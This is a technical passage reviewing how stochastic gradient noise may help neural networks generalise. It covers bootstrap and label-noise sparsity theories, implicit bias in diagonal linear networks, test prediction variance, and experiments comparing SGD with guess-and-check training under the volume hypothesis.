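In theory, gradient noise could help by leading training to solutions that depend less on the particular training sample or use fewer weights. But in the models where researchers have shown these effects most clearly, the better solutions are also flatter by some measure. Experiments with a few dozen training examples contradict the more radical view that most networks that fit the data generalise well, so noise hardly matters. With more data, however, networks chosen at random from those that fit the data compare better with networks trained by gradient methods.

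### Depending less on the sample

A different training sample would have led to somewhat different weights. Statisticians estimate this variability with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data and measures how much the result changes. Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argue that SGD does something similar. Each minibatch is a small resample of the training set, so the spread of minibatch gradients indicates how much the solution depends on the particular training sample. By favouring weights with a low trace of the noise covariance C, SGD would also reduce this dependence.

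Their theory considers what happens if one training example is replaced and training runs again. Let V be the average of δδᵀ, where δ is the resulting change in the final weights. If training ends with a small gradient and one example makes little difference, the expected generalisation gap is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}(HV)$$

As in the bound of Peng and colleagues, curvature matters only in combination with how much the weights vary between training samples, so a sharp solution can generalise well if training reaches nearly the same weights with any sample. Rescaling a weight doesn't change the product of its curvature and variance, because multiplying the weight by 10 divides its curvature by 100 and multiplies its variance by 100.

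Lan and colleagues tested the idea on a problem with two weights. They made 30 functions, each representing the loss on one example. Every function has a minimum at (7, 7) and a second hollow or hill at one of eight other points. A training set consists of 30 random draws from these functions, so some appear several times and others not at all. By chance, a training set can include many functions with a hollow at the same point, which can create a spurious minimum in the training loss.

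In the illustrated training set, the spurious minimum at (7, 1) is deeper and broader than the one at (7, 7), so choosing by either training loss or flatness would give the wrong solution. SGD nevertheless settled at (7, 7), where the gradients vary less. Over 100 starting points, its average test loss was 5.3, compared with between 11 and 14 for full-batch gradient descent, both with and without added Gaussian noise of constant strength.

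A simplified version shows how SGD can behave differently at two minima even when the training loss has the same shape around both. Suppose all 30 functions have a curvature of 1 at the good minimum. At the spurious one, six functions have a curvature of 5 and the others are flat, so the average curvature is also 1. At a distance θ from the good minimum, every function has the same gradient, θ, so there is no noise. At the same distance from the spurious minimum, SGD draws a gradient of 5θ a fifth of the time and zero otherwise, which gives a noise variance of 4θ². With a learning rate of 0.5, each step multiplies the average θ² by 0.25 at the good minimum and by 1.25 at the spurious one, so SGD stays at the good minimum and leaves the spurious one.

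This is the same instability that keeps SGD out of sharp minima. Batch sharpness, which uses the curvature of each minibatch's own loss, is 1 at the good minimum and 5 at the spurious one. The spurious minimum is flat in the full training loss but sharp in the loss of the few examples that create it. If the same thing happened in the experiment, the result contradicts an explanation based on the Hessian H of the full loss but fits one based on minibatch curvature.

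The test problem also makes low gradient variance a good guide to generalisation, because every function has a minimum at (7, 7). In a large network it can be a poor guide, because once the network fits every training example exactly, the gradient variance is zero however badly the network predicts on new data. The theorem linking variance on the training set to variance in the population applies as the number of examples goes to infinity, with the weights confined to a bounded region. In a network that can memorise its data, any benefit would therefore have to come earlier in training, before the fit is exact.

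Lan and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST with an added penalty on gradient variability. At low strengths, the penalty consistently reduced test loss compared with SGD and tuned weight decay. But to save computation, they penalised the squared length of each minibatch gradient, which is similar to the penalty Geiping and colleagues used in full-batch training. Where noise follows curvature, this penalty also favours flat solutions, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

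### Noise that shrinks unneeded weights

HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, studied a model in which noise removes weights that the task doesn't need. The output is

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{d} v_k^2\,x_k$$

and the loss is ¼(f − y)². Because the weights are squared, the derivative of the output with respect to vₖ is 2vₖxₖ. Adding a random error s to the label therefore changes the update of vₖ by ηs·xₖvₖ. A weight near zero receives hardly any noise, and a weight at zero receives none.

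Noise can shrink a weight even without a gradient if each step multiplies the weight by 1 + η or 1 − η at random. One step up and one step down together multiply it by (1 + η)(1 − η) = 1 − η², so the weight shrinks. With η = 0.1 and equal numbers of steps up and down, a weight that starts at 1 falls to about 0.007 after 1,000 steps. The average over many runs stays at 1 because a few runs reach very large values, but nearly all runs end close to zero. If the noise instead adds or subtracts a constant amount, the steps up and down cancel and the weight has no tendency to shrink.

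The gradient keeps the useful weights large while noise shrinks the others. HaoChen and colleagues proved that if only r of the d true weights are nonzero, SGD with label noise recovers them from on the order of r² examples, up to logarithmic factors. This works even from large starting weights, where full-batch gradient descent overfits. The theorem requires very strong label noise, which grows with d², and a learning rate that falls in three stages.

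The noise in each weight must depend on that weight's own size. If every weight received equal noise, scaled to the overall length of the weight vector, small weights would get too much noise and large ones too little. HaoChen and colleagues note that this would weaken the preference for sparse solutions.

### Is sparsity flatness under another name?

A model with three weights shows how sparsity and flatness are related. It multiplies each input coordinate by the square of its weight and adds the results. Take two training examples with inputs (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1), both with the label 1. The weights (1, t, t) fit both examples exactly for every t, because the last two terms cancel. If only the first coordinate matters, the correct solution has t = 0. For the new input (1, 1, 1), the right answer is then 1, but the model predicts 1 + 2t².

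These solutions form a valley of minima with curvatures of 2 and 4t² across it. The trace of H is 2 + 4t², so the sparse solution, at t = 0, is also the flattest. Label noise acts only across this valley and lowers the trace, so t falls toward zero.

Constant isotropic noise also pushes toward smaller t, but it makes the weights move randomly along the valley. An equilibrium distribution would have a probability density proportional to one over the square root of the product of the curvatures, which is proportional to 1/t when t isn't close to zero. Values from 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000 would then all be equally likely. The total probability would be infinite, so the weights never settle into a stable distribution.

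HaoChen and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a model whose true weights are all zero and that has at least three times as many weights as examples. With constant Gaussian noise of any strength, training this model has no equilibrium. The correct solution is the flattest, but there are so many slightly sharper solutions that their combined volume outweighs its advantage in flatness.

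They conclude that noise can create two preferences, one for flat solutions and one for solutions where the noise is weak. Constant noise produces only the preference for flatness, which is too weak in this model. But when flatness is measured by the trace of H, the solution with the least label noise is also the flattest, so sparse recovery can't show that the two preferences are separate. The preferences do favour different solutions in the network with two outputs and unequal label errors, where the solution with the least noise is the sharper one.

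In a larger test, HaoChen and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 with a batch size of 256. Gaussian noise of the best strength they tried raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Label noise raised it by about 15, enough to match training with a batch size of 26. All runs used the same learning rates and number of updates, so the small-batch runs had no advantage in either. This is good evidence that constant Gaussian noise is a poor substitute for small-batch noise, but accuracy alone can't show whether the better networks were sparser or flatter.

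### Noise that acts like smaller starting weights

Ordinary minibatch noise can also favour sparse solutions, even though it disappears once the model fits the data. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, showed this for the model that Li and colleagues also studied, in which each input has a coefficient β = p² − q². For an example with input x and error r, one SGD step gives

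$$p \to p\,(1-\eta r x),\qquad q \to q\,(1+\eta r x)$$

The product pq is therefore multiplied by 1 − η²r²x². In full-batch training with very small steps, pq stays constant, but minibatch noise shrinks it as long as errors remain.

This matters because pq records how large the weights were at the start. In this model, small starting weights lead gradient descent to sparse solutions, while large ones lead to a low sum of squared coefficients. Pesme and colleagues proved, for a continuous-time version of SGD, that the final solution is the one gradient descent without noise would reach from a smaller starting size:

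$$\alpha_\infty=\alpha\,\exp\left(-2\eta\, m\int_0^\infty L\,dt\right)$$

Here α is the actual starting size of the weights, m is the mean square of the input, and t is the number of steps times η. The integral adds up the training loss over the whole run. If η = 0.1, m = 1 and the integral is 10, SGD behaves as if its starting weights were about 0.14 times their actual size. The effect is stronger when the loss falls more slowly.

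They tested this with 40 examples and 100 inputs, only five of which mattered. SGD predicted better than full-batch gradient descent from the same starting weights. But when full-batch training started from the smaller weights that the formula gives for the SGD run, it reached about the same solution as SGD without any noise. Noise was therefore not necessary for good predictions in this model, though small starting weights make training slower.

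In this explanation, noise makes the model both sparser and flatter by shrinking the product pq. The trace of H increases with p² + q², which equals √(β² + 4p²q²). For the same coefficients, and so the same predictions, a smaller pq therefore means a smaller trace. For example, if β = 0 and pq falls from 0.25 to 0.01, p² + q² falls from 0.5 to 0.02.

Unlike the flatness account, the theory predicts that more noise and smaller starting weights should have similar effects. But when Sclocchi and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, more noise made predictions worse during lazy training, while reducing the output scale, which plays a similar role to smaller starting weights, made them better. They conclude that the equivalence doesn't hold in general.

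### Weight fluctuations and prediction variance

Weight fluctuations also make a network's predictions fluctuate. Arpit (2026), in *TPV*, calls the average squared change in the outputs on test inputs the test prediction variance. For small, random changes in the weights that average to zero,

$$\mathrm{TPV}\approx\mathrm{Tr}(G_{\text{test}}\,\Sigma)$$

Here Σ is the covariance of the weight fluctuations, and G_test is the average of ggᵀ over test inputs, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. With squared error and noiseless test labels, the expected test error is this variance plus the squared error of the network at the centre of the fluctuations.

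Whether flatness lowers the prediction variance depends on how the weights fluctuate. The table gives the contribution to this variance from one direction with curvature λ, for squared error, a small learning rate, and G_test = H. M is the number of batches in an epoch, and c₀ and s are constants.

| Gradient noise | Weight variance | Contribution to prediction variance | Effect of halving λ |
|---|---|---|---|
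| Constant, c₀ | ηc₀/(2λ) | ηc₀/2 | No change |
| Proportional to curvature, sλ | ηs/2 | ηsλ/2 | Halves it |
| sλ, cancelling over each epoch, in a very flat direction | η²sMλ/6 | η²sMλ²/6 | Reduces it to a quarter |

As with the average training loss, flatter solutions have no advantage under inverse-curvature scaling. Arpit reports that test prediction variance supports the preference for wide minima under SGD noise. In these calculations, that result depends on noise that grows with curvature.

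However, noise causes this harmful variance in predictions, which would be zero without fluctuations. Flatness only reduces it, as does lowering the learning rate at the end of training. The variance also doesn't easily explain the generalisation gap. Arpit proved that, in very wide networks, the variance on training inputs approaches the variance on test inputs, assuming changes are equally strong in all directions. In 324 experiments with synthetic data, the two variances were usually close, however large the generalisation gap was. Fluctuations therefore seem to harm predictions on training data about as much as on new data.

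Arpit found that the variance correlates with test loss among networks with low training loss, but the correlation was usually reversed among those with high training loss. The measure may help choose between trained networks, but the correlation doesn't show that less fluctuation made them better.

Errors in the training labels lead to a different result. Let λ be the curvature along a direction on the training data, and λ_test the corresponding value on test inputs. With N examples and a label-error variance of σ², Arpit's formula gives a contribution of

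$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\lambda_{\text{test}}}{N\lambda}$$

If λ and λ_test are equal, every direction contributes σ²/N, however sharp it is. If λ is 0.01 and λ_test is 1, the contribution is 100 times as large. Low curvature on the training data makes predictions worse in this case, because the data hardly determine the weights in that direction. Label errors can then move the weights a long way, and predictions on new inputs are sensitive to the change.

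### Networks found without gradients

All these explanations assume that the training algorithm selects a good solution from many bad ones. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) questioned that assumption in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* by training networks without gradients. Their simplest method, guess and check, draws all the weights at random and keeps the network only if it classifies every training example correctly. Their volume hypothesis is that networks that generalise well take up most of the region of weight space that fits the data.

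The volume hypothesis resembles the preference for wide basins at constant temperature, but it doesn't require any single minimum to be wide. Fan and colleagues point out that many small minima with similar test performance can together have the largest volume. For example, 1,000 sharp minima with a volume of 1 each have ten times the total volume of one flat minimum with a volume of 100. The hypothesis therefore allows typical solutions to be sharp and still generalise well.

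The tests were small because random guessing rarely fits many examples. In *Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides for a talk on the work, Chiang and colleagues describe a LeNet with more than 10,000 weights, trained on 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. After normalising the weights, they compared networks with similar training losses and found that guess and check performed about as well as SGD. They acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most randomly drawn networks have higher losses. On larger datasets, search methods that improve a network by trial and error had similar accuracy to SGD, but Chiang and colleagues say that these tests don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

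Peleg and Hein (2024) found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues had drawn its starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes the outputs very large. Once such a network classifies its training data correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny, so SGD nearly stops. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy from these starting weights, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

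Peleg and Hein also varied the networks' width and depth. Widening the networks improved SGD's results but hardly affected random selection, so the benefit of width came from training. Adding depth made both methods do worse, which suggests that the architecture caused the harm.

Later work suggests that training matters less when there is more data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a physics method for estimating how many states of a system have a given property. The algorithm moves at random between sets of weights and increasingly avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited often. Once it visits all combinations about equally, how strongly it avoids each one shows how common that combination is among all sets of weights.

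They applied it to three networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. The training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The advantage of gradient training over random selection generally shrank as the number of images grew. Pakman and colleagues suggest this explains why Peleg and Hein found a clear benefit from SGD with at most 32 examples, while molecular-dynamics estimates on larger datasets supported the volume hypothesis. Even in those estimates, the effect disappeared in one case when the network was wide enough.

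Six hundred images is still a very small training set, and networks with ordinary weights may behave differently from networks with binary ones. These experiments also compare guess-and-check with gradient training as a whole. Full-batch gradient descent might have the same advantage as SGD, so a gap between SGD and guess-and-check doesn't show that gradient noise is useful. If the gap does close on larger datasets, though, there is less for any property of the training algorithm to explain, including curvature-dependent noise.
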